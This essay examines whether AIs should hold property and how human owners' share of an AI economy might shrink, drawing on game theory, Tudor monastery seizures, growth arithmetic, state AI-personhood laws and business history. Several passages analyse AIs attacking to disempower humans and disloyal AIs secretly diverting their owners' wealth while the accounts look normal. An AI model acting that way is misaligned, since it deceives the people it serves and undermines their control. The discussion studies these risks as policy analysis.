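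Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, compares AIs to taxpayers. He says that an American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it towards older people, some of them millionaires. Few would give that much voluntarily, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well. A 99% tax, or a ban on working, would make those alternatives more attractive. Patel infers that people should let AIs prosper under human law and tax them moderately. People can make this offer from a strong position because they start with the computers, capital and factories. An AI that left to build its own economy would fall behind others that stayed and leased these things.

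This explains why an individual AI might pay its taxes, but not why the tax office would keep collecting them for people. American taxpayers face a state that answers partly to pensioners. If AIs did most of the state's work and produced most of its revenue, its officials might have less reason to listen to human voters. A reader replying to Patel raises this objection, adding that groups that kept political power after losing all their economic power seem rare or nonexistent. The reader mentions European aristocracies, whose decline a later section examines. The early leverage Patel describes also weakens over time, since AIs can eventually build their own factories.

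### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the problem as a formal game. They assume an AI that plans over long periods, has some goals its owners don't share, and is strong enough that it might win a conflict. Under present law, its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own aims.

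| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the exact numbers matter less than their order.

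A treaty not to attack would not help, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted is also unreliable, because any benefit to AIs comes at humans' expense. With the payoffs above, humans could exploit AIs, keeping 3,500 and leaving them 1,500. The AIs would obey because fighting back would bring them only 1,000, and humans would get more than the 3,000 they get from ignoring the AIs. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would exist, because the AIs would still need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, which together exceed 3,999.

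Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each completed trade brings each side 3 units, far less than the 5,000 it could gain from a successful attack. But trade can be repeated, and an attack would end it for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, which is more than the attack would have brought.

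This leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Discounting can make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each round counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. A chance of more than 1 in 1,667 per round that trade will break down would also keep the value below 5,000. With one trade a day, the parties could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one a week, the limit is about 3% a year, so any real fear of a breakdown could make attacking more attractive.

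Even with contracts, conflict can be as stable an outcome as peace, because each side will trade if it expects the other to trade and attack if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights while they are still weak would show that humans intended to cooperate. On this view, legal rights work partly as a signal, which makes their model similar to Assadi's account of property as a shared expectation.

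Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on human work staying valuable to AIs, which is possible even if AIs do everything better. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI that was short of chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers. But an AI that was short of energy would be competing with people for what they need to live, and might do better to let them starve. Cooperation also fails if either side can foresee a final round of trade, because the loss of future trade would then no longer deter an attack. An AI strong enough to win without losses would have no reason to bargain, and rights might help a weaker AI gather the resources to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight.

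Assadi's version does not depend on human labour having any value, which makes it more useful for the long run. But it relies much more on the fear of being the next to lose one's rights, which can be tested against history.

### The English monasteries

In 1535 the monasteries of England and Wales were rich, had clear legal title to their land and could not defend themselves. There were more than 800 religious houses, some with titles older than the Norman Conquest. Historians working from a royal survey of that year estimate their net income at about £136,000, probably more than the Crown's ordinary revenue.

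In 1536 Parliament gave Henry VIII the monasteries with incomes below £200 a year. The Act praised the larger monasteries for keeping religion well. The bill passed even though nearly 30 of their heads sat in the House of Lords. Their position was like that of Assadi's less capable AIs, who ought to see that a rule used against the weakest may soon be used against them. Over the next few years royal commissioners pressed the larger houses to surrender one by one, and a second Act in 1539 confirmed the king's title. Waltham Abbey, the last, surrendered in March 1540, four years after the first Act, ending rights that had lasted for centuries.

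The monks did have defenders. In the autumn of 1536 about 30,000 northern rebels joined the Pilgrimage of Grace and reopened several monasteries. Henry VIII's commander promised concessions, the rebels went home, and Henry executed their leaders the next year. In late 1539 he also executed the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester.

England's economy did not collapse as Russia's had. Tenants farmed the same fields and paid rent to a new landlord. The Crown honoured most leases, paid pensions to most of the monks who surrendered, and had sold or given away more than half of the land by 1547. Landowners who might have feared for their own estates became buyers. Property rights had not protected the monks, but they did protect these buyers, who kept their purchases with the consent of the Pope's representative when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s.

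Church bodies were right to fear that the Crown would take their property next, but other owners were mostly wrong to. In 1547 the Crown took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, but it did not go on to take the gentry's estates. A regime that excluded only humans would look much like this, and the example counts heavily against the idea that expropriating one class of owner must undermine all the others.

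### Pensioners and other survivors

American pensioners have a weaker legal claim than the monks had. In 1960 the Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no accrued property right in Social Security benefits, so Congress could cut them by ordinary statute. Congress has trimmed them, for instance by deciding in 1983 to raise the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67, but it has never come near abolishing them. Older people vote in large numbers, and most younger people expect to claim a pension one day.

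Votes protect pensioners only against a government that needs those votes. After 2010, Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly because they depended on loans from foreign creditors, whom Greek pensioners could not vote out. The English abbots had seats in Parliament, but these did little to protect them from a king who could have them executed and could offer land to the other members.

Some groups keep their property even though they can't vote. Salib and Goldstein mention foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants, whose contracts American courts enforce. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the governments would then lose the benefits of dealing with them. This protection lasts as long as the outsiders have something to offer. The monks offered prayer, teaching and charity, which Henry VIII could do without or hoped to get elsewhere.

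The harm a seizure does deters it only if the people deciding on it suffer that harm. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. According to a historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote, creditors could not recover loans from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Assadi would predict this damage, but it fell mostly on the country's trade, and the Inquisition used the confiscated assets to find more victims. Assadi concedes something similar about the Cherokees. Andrew Jackson's government drove them from land that federal treaties had guaranteed, even though Assadi considers this irrational because other tribes then had good reason not to trust American offers and the later wars were costly.

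Allies matter most when they have forces of their own. Henry VIII had ended the Pope's authority in England in 1534, and no foreign power intervened for the monasteries. In the AI case, the most useful allies would be AIs that could resist a seizure and would probably be worse off if it succeeded.

Whether existing rights survive seems to depend even more on how easily the takers can separate the victims from everyone else. English squires could support seizing the monasteries' land because they were in no danger of being classed as monasteries themselves. Almost any worker, however, can expect to become a pensioner, and so has a reason to protect pensions. By this measure human owners look more like the monasteries, because lawmakers can distinguish people from AIs at least as easily as they could distinguish monks from laymen. But human voters, judges and soldiers still control enforcement,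 which works in people's favour.

Joint ownership could make it harder to separate human property rights from those of AIs. If AIs held shares in the same companies as people, and had lent money against human-owned land, cancelling the human titles would cast doubt on the AIs' own assets. A careful lawmaker can limit this problem, as Henry's Acts did by keeping the leases and changing only the landlord. Joint ownership also means giving AIs part of the economy in return for a safer title to the rest. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, since they will earn more than people and invest their earnings, and none of that would breach anyone's rights.

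## How fast would human owners' share of an AI economy shrink?

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, but there is also a good case that AI will instead make existing owners more powerful than ever. The blogger L Rudolf L argues that capital will matter more once it can replace labour. By capital he means factories, data centres and software, and the money to pay for them.

Money is currently a poor way to get results, because results depend on unusually able people. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Talented people are rare, investors who lack talent in a field are poor judges of it, and the best people often care about things other than pay. AI removes most of these obstacles. Anyone who can afford the chips can run another copy of a star AI, which is impossible with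 a star researcher. A venture capital fund might run hundreds of AI start-ups itself instead of looking for founders. Newcomers could then no longer overtake the rich through talent, and whoever had capital at the start would have a lasting advantage. Rudolf dislikes this prospect, which he thinks could leave society static under a permanent ruling caste.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Patel explain why owners of capital do not already receive all income. Workers can use only so much capital, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each additional piece earns less and wages rise. In rich countries, capital's share of income has stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots can use the extra hammers, additional capital remains useful and the owners' share rises towards 100%. According to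 Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, every standard model of automation and growth implies that labour's share will fall towards zero if automation goes far enough.

Most people own little of the capital that would benefit. Trammell points out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. For the poorer half of Americans, housing makes up about half their wealth, and ordinary houses would be of little use in an AI economy. So even if humans as a group kept all the income in the world, most of them could receive almost none of it directly.

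### Why owning capital may not be enough

Beren Millidge, the AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on this question, accepts that people may start with all the capital and become much richer. But he still expects their share of the economy to shrink, as he says the landed aristocracy's share did during the Industrial Revolution.

New technology changes which assets are valuable. Capital once meant mostly farmland, but factories and railways earned more and could expand much faster. In an AI economy the best assets may be chips, AI systems or things nobody has invented yet. An owner can sell her old assets and buy these, but only if she recognises them in time. Human owners as a group cannot make the switch just by trading with one another, because whenever one of them sells an old asset, another has to buy it.

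She could try buying a little of everything to avoid guessing. Index funds do this for large listed companies, but in a technological upheaval most growth comes from firms too new to be in the index. Ordinary investors can reach those firms only through a chain of pension and venture funds, each of which takes a cut. The most successful newcomers may not need much outside money. Some internet companies grew from tiny investments, so their founders kept most of the shares.

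AIs could also gain by doing business with people. Suppose a human owner rents out computers at $10 an hour, and three independent AI businesses can make $10, $15 and $40 from an hour's use. The owner collects $30, and the AIs keep $35. This $35 is leakage, which the AIs could save and reinvest. To capture that too, the owner would have to charge each business the most it could pay, which would require knowing its affairs as well as it does. Millidge argues that medieval landlords came close to this because the yield of a field was predictable and tenants had few alternatives. The value of a new AI business would be much harder for an outsider to predict.

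Shareholders also tend to have little control over managers, who know the firm better and have more reason to focus on it. Millidge expects AI managers to widen this gap so much that people may lose real authority over companies long before they lose their share of the economy.

### What a small leak does over time

Millidge claims that owners can keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all the new value. His reasoning is that a small leak compounds. Suppose a fraction *l* of the original owners' wealth passes to AIs in each round of growth, and the AIs keep whatever they get. After *n* rounds, the original owners' share is

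(1 − *l*)ⁿ

If human owners lose 10% of their remaining share each round, they have 90% of their original share after one round, 81% after two and about 73% after three. The share never reaches zero, but it halves at regular intervals.

| Leakage per round | Rounds until the share halves | Share after 10 rounds | Rounds until the share halves if only new wealth leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% | 138 |
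| 10% | 6.6 | 35% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | 2.4 |

The formula applies the leak to all the owners' wealth, including what they had before the round. That makes sense if each round makes old assets nearly worthless, or if the economy grows so much that old wealth becomes a tiny part of the total. The last column of the table applies the leak only to new wealth, in an economy that doubles each round. With a 10% leak, owners who start with 100 produce another 100, lose 10 of it and finish with 190 out of 200, or 95%. Their share then takes about twice as long to halve as it does under the formula.

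Millidge doesn't specify how long a round lasts, only that rounds get shorter as growth speeds up. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, it lasts about 23 years at 3% growth and 2.3 years at 30%. A 10% leak from all wealth each round would then halve the owners' share in about 150 years at 3% growth and 15 years at 30%. Millidge guesses, without giving data, that established owners get less than half of new value today and that they did in the Industrial Revolution too. He expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, because AIs would have to build power stations, chip factories and much else.

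The model also assumes that no wealth flows back to people. If they recover a fraction *m* of AI wealth in each round, for instance through taxes, their share settles at *m*/(*l* + *m*) instead of falling towards zero. With a 10% leak, recovering 10% each round leaves people with half of all wealth in the long run, and recovering 30% leaves them with three-quarters.

Millidge's estimate of the leak comes from economies in which the newcomers were people. Small firms that grow very quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones, account for a significant part of growth each year. Founders and early employees own much of these firms, which prevents all the new wealth from going to the biggest investors of the past. Trammell expects this "wealth churn" to stop once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns. An AI founder's shares would belong to its owner, so the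 leak could shrink almost to nothing even while technology was changing faster than ever.

### What a difference in growth does

Even without further leakage, AIs could gain by investing better than people, or by saving more, once they had something to invest.

Suppose AIs start with a thousandth as much wealth as people, and the annual growth rate of their wealth is higher by *d*, with both rates compounding continuously. After *t* years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is e^(*dt*)/1,000. AI wealth equals human wealth when e^(*dt*) reaches 1,000, which takes ln(1,000)/*d*, or about 6.9/*d*, years.

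| Difference in growth per year | AIs hold 10% of all wealth | AIs and people are equal | AIs hold 90% of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 471 years | 691 years | 910 years |
| 5 percentage points | 94 years | 138 years | 182 years |
| 50 percentage points | 9 years | 14 years | 18 years |

People still own more than 90% of everything for about two-thirds of the time before AI's holdings equal theirs. Anyone looking at ownership figures during those years would see little cause for alarm, although the growth rates would already have determined the outcome. If the growth rates differ by 50 percentage points, the human share then falls from 90% to 10% in about nine years.

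The time until AIs' wealth equals humans' depends much less on the AIs' starting stake than on the gap in growth rates. If they began with a ten-thousandth of human wealth instead of a thousandth, equality would come 46 years later at a gap of 5 points, but less than 5 years later at a gap of 50. Halving the gap doubles every number in the table. Laws that keep AIs from acquiring their first assets would therefore delay equality for long only if AI wealth would grow not much faster than human wealth.

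If everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, no one's share is diluted. People who own 99.9% of an economy still own 99.9% after everyone's wealth has doubled 20 times. Fast growth alone therefore doesn't change the shares, although Millidge treats it as a separate cause of dilution. It matters because it can shorten the rounds in which wealth leaks, and because large differences in growth are possible only when something is growing quickly.

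AI wealth can grow faster than human wealth even if AIs are no better at investing. Suppose everyone earns a 20% annual return, people spend a quarter of their income, and AIs reinvest all of theirs. Human wealth then grows at 15% a year and AI wealth at 20%. If returns rose a lot, people could narrow this gap by spending a smaller share of their much larger income and still live better than before.

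The same arithmetic applies to human owners, so a family with a thousandth of everyone else's wealth would also catch up in 138 years if its wealth grew 5 percentage points faster. Rich people already tend to save more, and they can earn higher returns because they have access to better managers and to private companies. Trammell expects almost everything to end up with the people who were wealthiest when AI replaced labour, or their heirs, and among them, with those who saved most. High taxes on capital could prevent this. Without them, most people might lose nearly all their share of the economy to other people before AIs owned anything.

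### Would AIs have any wealth of their own?

In both models, AIs hold wealth in their own right. Tom Davidson questions this assumption in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Competition may force a company to hand its work over to AIs and stop checking what they do, but it does not force the shareholders to give up the profits. A human can compete by telling her AIs to make as much money as possible for her, without overseeing them at all. If AIs earn no wages, all the economy's income goes to whoever owns the capital.

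Suppose AIs do earn wages. If an hour of an AI's work sells for $5 and the computing power costs $1, developers can profit by running more copies. This pushes the price of the work towards $1, until the AIs spend all their pay on computing power. They then have nothing left to invest, so the gap in growth rates has no effect. If AIs somehow kept earning more than their computing costs, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

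Davidson expects these forces to produce an extreme concentration of wealth, because only a small fraction of humans own much capital, but he expects some humans to remain in charge. He thinks that all humans losing power despite developers solving technical alignment is ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Millidge partly agrees. He says there is little direct economic incentive to build AIs that work for themselves, since AIs under human control are more useful to the people paying for them. He expects independent AIs to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. This is a large concession, because the leak he describes depends on AIs that can keep what they earn.

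In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit and others replied that his argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. Some companies earn more than their costs for a long time, because their costs per unit fall as they grow or because customers want to be where other customers are. Davidson accepted that AI wages would not fall all the way to the limit, though he thought they might come close. Even a small gap matters in the two-owner model, because tiny savings would be enough for AIs to start with if their wealth grew quickly enough.

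A tax would be harder to collect than it appears, because an AI spends mainly on computing power, whether for living costs, luxuries or expanding its business. A tax office would have trouble telling these apart, and AIs could make this harder still by organising themselves into companies. Tax offices already have similar trouble with multinational firms.

The replies also raised the problem of relying on the state. A worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, but a person who lives entirely on dividends or benefits may have nothing left if she loses them. After full automation, nearly everybody would live this way, and a single change in the law could ruin them. Davidson suggests giving everyone a lump sum from AI taxes and requiring them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then not need a government payment each year, although they would still need the courts to protect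 their property.

Kulveit also doubted that people could buy into all the new industries, for the reasons Millidge gives. Davidson answered that AIs could choose investments for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients now. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that the law bars most people from the private deals that create the largest fortunes. But it also bars AIs, so the restriction mainly helps the humans who have access.

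How fast the human share shrinks depends largely on whether the AIs that people own work for them. If they do, earlier upheavals are a poor comparison. It would be like an industrial revolution in which landowners with half of all capital also had half of the inventors and factory managers working loyally for them. Their share would have no particular reason to fall. If the AIs are unreliable, people can lose most of the benefit while keeping full legal ownership, and official statistics could still record a human share of 100%. In the most convincing version of this problem that Davidson could construct, people have to use AIs to stay competitive, but the AIs divert more than 99% of the value to their own purposes.

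### What the law lets AIs own

American law does not treat AI systems as persons, so they can't own property. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted their bills between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

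The early laws mentioned AI alongside animals and rivers, but newer bills deal with AI alone. Missouri's *HB 1769* would exclude AI from the definition of a person for all purposes of state law, and Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Both bills, and one in Wisconsin, would specifically bar AIs from owning property or holding corporate office.

AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, since AIs already had no such rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through case law. Judges could realistically do this otherwise, because courts reason by analogy and already treat companies as persons for many purposes. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, names the rights of business corporations as one possible basis for such a ruling.

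Companies are also the most obvious way around a ban. A company is a legal person and can own almost anything, and the laws that states have passed so far do not address whether something that isn't a person may run one. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez). One suggested method is for a person to set up a limited liability company (LLC), write an operating agreement that puts software in control, and then resign as its only member. If the courts accepted the arrangement, the company would hold property that no human owned.

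It is uncertain whether they would. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission that people could use an AI agent to raise money or buy companies, but probably not to start an LLC, because the state's rules require human involvement at several points.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill on AI-run companies would prohibit ownerless ones. Each company must have a single member, either a living person or an ordinary Delaware business entity, and a company without a member dissolves. A person's membership ends when she dies, so the company dissolves unless she has already transferred it. The member is entitled to all the profits and may withdraw them at any time, as long as enough capital remains. Under these terms, an AI-run company could grow enormous without reducing human owners' share of the economy.

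The draft bars one AI company from being a member of another, but its definition of a member does not appear to exclude an ordinary LLC that an AI company owns. Two AI companies might therefore end up owning each other through a pair of LLCs, with no human ultimately owning either. The state committee that chooses participants could refuse such an arrangement if it noticed it.

The proposal already has opponents. In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that machine-only companies would lead step by step to wider AI rights and human disempowerment. They want the law to require that a natural person control each AI system.

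Other governments may be more welcoming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out the idea of "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*. The institute, where Aguirre works, opposes AI personhood and cites a poll from the same month in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. But American voters can't stop another country from registering non-human corporations, which could then do business abroad.

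An AI could also hold money without a company. Banks ask for proof of identity, but anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, and other people later sent it digital tokens worth far more. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. If only the AI had the key, a court could rule that the money belonged to someone else but have no way to collect it. The AI would still have to spend the money, though, and its suppliers of chips and electricity would mostly be companies that courts can reach. AI Frontiers suggests that legislators who worry about AIs accumulating wealth should restrict their access to bank accounts and stock markets, which would address the problem more precisely than a general ban on legal personhood.

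Those who cannot legally own property can sometimes still accumulate wealth, as Roman slaves did. A master could let his slave run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally remained the master's. Many slaves saved enough from these funds to buy their freedom. Masters allowed this because slaves with something to gain worked harder and made them more money. Owners of AI companies might likewise leave the profits in an AI's hands for years because it invests them well, and each year's reinvestment would add to what the AI controlled.

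### When dilution would happen

AIs' legal share can grow only if they, or ownerless companies they run, can keep property. Very few, if any, can do so now, and more states are moving to forbid it than to allow it. AIs must also earn more than their computing power costs. Davidson's argument about copies makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even then, people's share shrinks only if AI wealth grows faster than theirs after taxes and spending, or if more wealth keeps passing from people to AIs than comes back. If governments taxed AI income at 50%, and people paid no tax on their investments and spent a tenth of what they earned, AIs would need to earn more than 1.8 times the human rate of return to gain any share. That would be easy for a superhuman investor competing against people who pick their own stocks, but much harder against people whose money is managed by an equally capable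 and loyal AI. A lasting gap in returns therefore requires that most human wealth is in old assets, or that the AIs managing it are worse or less loyal than the ones working for themselves.

If the AIs are disloyal, they don't need legal ownership to control wealth. An AI that manages a person's fortune can use the factories, chips and energy bought with it for its own aims, while every asset stays in that person's name. A ban on AI property would not prevent this, and the owner might not see it in the accounts.

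## How long have established firms held out against better technology?

Millidge guessed that established owners capture less than half of the value a new technology creates, but he gave no data. Some data comes from business history, where researchers have followed many established firms after a rival introduced better technology. Some of these firms lost half their market within a year, while others led their markets for decades with inferior machines. Much of the difference comes from what the newcomers needed besides the technology.

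### Complementary assets

In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, uses the case to show that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service, rather than to the inventor. Here they went to General Electric's medical division, which hospitals already trusted for quality and service.

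Teece divides these assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets are available to anyone at the market price. A new brand of running shoe, for example, can be made mostly with general-purpose equipment. A specialised asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on it, while a cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and that equipment had little other use.

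How much the assets matter depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention. An inventor that can keep its invention secret, as Coca-Cola can with its formula, has time to build or buy whatever else it needs. But most inventions are easier to copy, and rivals can often get around a patent at modest cost. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately with far better distribution.

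Teece thinks complementary assets make little difference while several designs are still competing, but become critical once one design wins and firms start competing on price. An incumbent's stored power can therefore seem unimportant in the early years of a technology and still determine who profits from it later.

### A century of typesetting

*Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997), the best-known study of an incumbent protected in this way, covers makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. In 1886 Ottmar Mergenthaler invented the Linotype, which cast type from molten metal as an operator worked a keyboard. His company, Mergenthaler Linotype, dominated the industry along with Intertype and Monotype. Three new technologies later arrived in less than 30 years. Machines that set type photographically, using a xenon flash, appeared in 1949. Cathode ray tubes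 replaced the flash about a decade later, and lasers became the standard after 1976.

Nearly every change in typesetting technology made the old firms' expertise redundant, and they struggled to build good machines of the next generation. Newcomers' machines were technically better, yet they made serious inroads only in the move from hot metal to photography, according to the economist Joshua Gans's article *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016). The newcomers lacked fonts. Newspapers and publishers wanted to keep the look their readers knew, and the established firm Mergenthaler had more than 1,000 typefaces by 1900. A customer who wanted Helvetica had to go to Mergenthaler.

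Gans (2016) notes in *The Other Disruption* that Mergenthaler's only intellectual property in Helvetica was a trademark on the name. But until typesetting became digital, it was hard to sell a font separately from the machine that set it, so customers who wanted the typeface bought the machine too.

All three incumbents had font libraries, yet they did not do equally well. Intertype was first to market with a photographic machine, but it had added the new technology to its old design. Mergenthaler's first attempt failed. It then recruited specialists, put them to work with an existing team and designed a new machine from scratch. This took ten years, during which its fonts kept customers loyal. Monotype converted too slowly and ended up in receivership, according to the trade magazine Printing Impressions. Tripsas treats complementary assets such as fonts as one of three factors, together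 with investment and technical capability. In an interview for UC Santa Barbara's *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, she describes the font libraries as a buffer that gave the firms time to adapt.

The typefaces outlasted the typesetting machines. Adobe licensed Mergenthaler's typefaces for its desktop publishing system, which helped make the machines unnecessary. Compugraphic, a pioneer of phototypesetting, later acquired Monotype. Label & Narrow Web's *Renowned names* (2006) reports that Monotype's successor bought Linotype in 2006, mainly for its library, which had grown to 6,000 typefaces. This stored asset was still valuable after 120 years, but by then it had passed to different owners.

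Incumbents that made photolithographic aligners, machines used in manufacturing microprocessors, had much less time, according to research by Rebecca Henderson that Gans describes. The industry went through four changes in how the machines' parts fitted together. On average, newcomers took more than half the market in their first year, while an incumbent that was first with a new design gained only 7%. Kasper Instruments, an incumbent, launched an important improvement in 1973, but it did not understand that the rest of the machine had to change too, and customers rejected it. The improvement succeeded only when Canon introduced a better version in the late 1970s. Canon was the only incumbent that kept its market share throughout, which Henderson attributes to teams whose experience covered several generations of the technology.

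### When the newcomer can buy everything it needs

Typesetting and photolithography are single cases, but Rothaermel and Hill (2005) compared four industries from 1972 to 1997 in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*. In each, a new technology made the incumbents' research and production skills much less valuable. The industries differed in the assets firms needed to sell the new products.

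| Industry | New technology | Assets needed | Incumbents' returns | Year the trend in return on equity changed | New alliances per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Fell | 1983 | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Fell | 1981 | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialised | Rose | 1986 | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Mobile telephony | Specialised | Rose | 1985 | 53 |

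Makers of personal computers used off-the-shelf parts and sold through shops. The incumbents' sales forces were used to selling expensive machines to the computing departments of large companies, and had little to offer personal computer makers. In steel, small mills used electric arc furnaces to melt scrap instead of starting from iron ore, and they sold their product through existing independent resellers. Their share of the US market grew from zero to half in about 30 years.

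Biotechnology was at least as great a technical shock. By one estimate, a drug researcher who moved to genetic engineering lost over 80% of the value of their old skills. But a new drug still had to pass the same clinical trials and reach the same doctors, which could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years. The start-up Genentech developed the first biotechnology drug, a human insulin, and the incumbent Eli Lilly took it through trials and sold it from 1982. Mobile phone companies likewise needed the incumbents' switching networks to connect most of their calls. In both industries the newcomers made deals with the incumbents instead of replacing them, and the incumbents' profits rose.

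The evidence covers only four industries with one shock each, and other events also affected them. American steelmakers also bore pension and health costs they had agreed to while trade barriers protected them. The US government had just broken up the Bell telephone monopoly when mobile networks appeared. The telecommunications result is also much weaker when Rothaermel and Hill measure return on assets instead of return on equity. Still, the contrast in alliances is large and fits the explanation well.

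In the same study, cash seemed to help incumbents more where the assets were generic, probably because buying a newcomer outright was the main way to get the technology. This effect appeared only in return on equity. Where the assets were specialised, the incumbent's own research ability helped more. A firm has to understand a new technology fairly well to choose the right partner, and human owners would have the same difficulty choosing AI-era investments.

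These results suggest that the law can be one of the strongest complementary assets. A firm with better technology still has to run the drug trials that the regulator requires. If AI-run firms needed a human licence-holder to operate, those licence-holders would be in something like Eli Lilly's position. If the firms could rent or buy everything they needed, human incumbents would be in a position closer to that of the old steel companies.

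### How often does disruption destroy the incumbent?

The popular view of how established firms fare against new technology comes from Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He argued that well-run companies fail because they listen to their best customers. They keep improving their products for those customers and ignore a newcomer's cheaper, inferior product that appeals to people at the edge of the market. That product improves until it takes the main market too. Christensen wrote that such newcomers displace the leaders "nearly every time".

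In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 examples from two books by Christensen, the second written with Michael Raynor. They consulted 79 experts on the industries concerned and did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation. Gans's blog post *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly) gives the number of cases that fitted each element of the theory.

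| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 60 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | 30 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 29 |
| All four | 7 | 70 |

King and Baatartogtokh found that only 9% of the cases, including Amazon and Salesforce, fitted the whole theory of disruptive innovation. In many others, something else had hurt the incumbents. In at least 40% of the cases, the advantages of size had changed, as when railways let a few big meatpackers undersell local butchers. In at least 30%, they think the incumbents were outnumbered. Thousands of firms tried ideas for using the internet, and most failed, but there were so many that some were likely to find the best ideas. This is worrying if AI makes it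 cheap to start firms, because incumbents could lose in this way without making any mistake.

The 9% figure is harsher than it looks because it depends heavily on the test about customers' needs. Only 17 cases passed that test, so no more than 17 could have passed all four. Gans calls that element a sideshow. He would look only at the 53 cases in which incumbents were improving their products, and ask how many of those firms suffered a blow they never recovered from. The published totals don't show how many did. They show only that between 24 and 48 of the 53 floundered, which is a weaker test than the one Gans wants. A co-author of the paper replied under his post that customers' unmet or exceeded needs are central to Christensen's explanation, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves.

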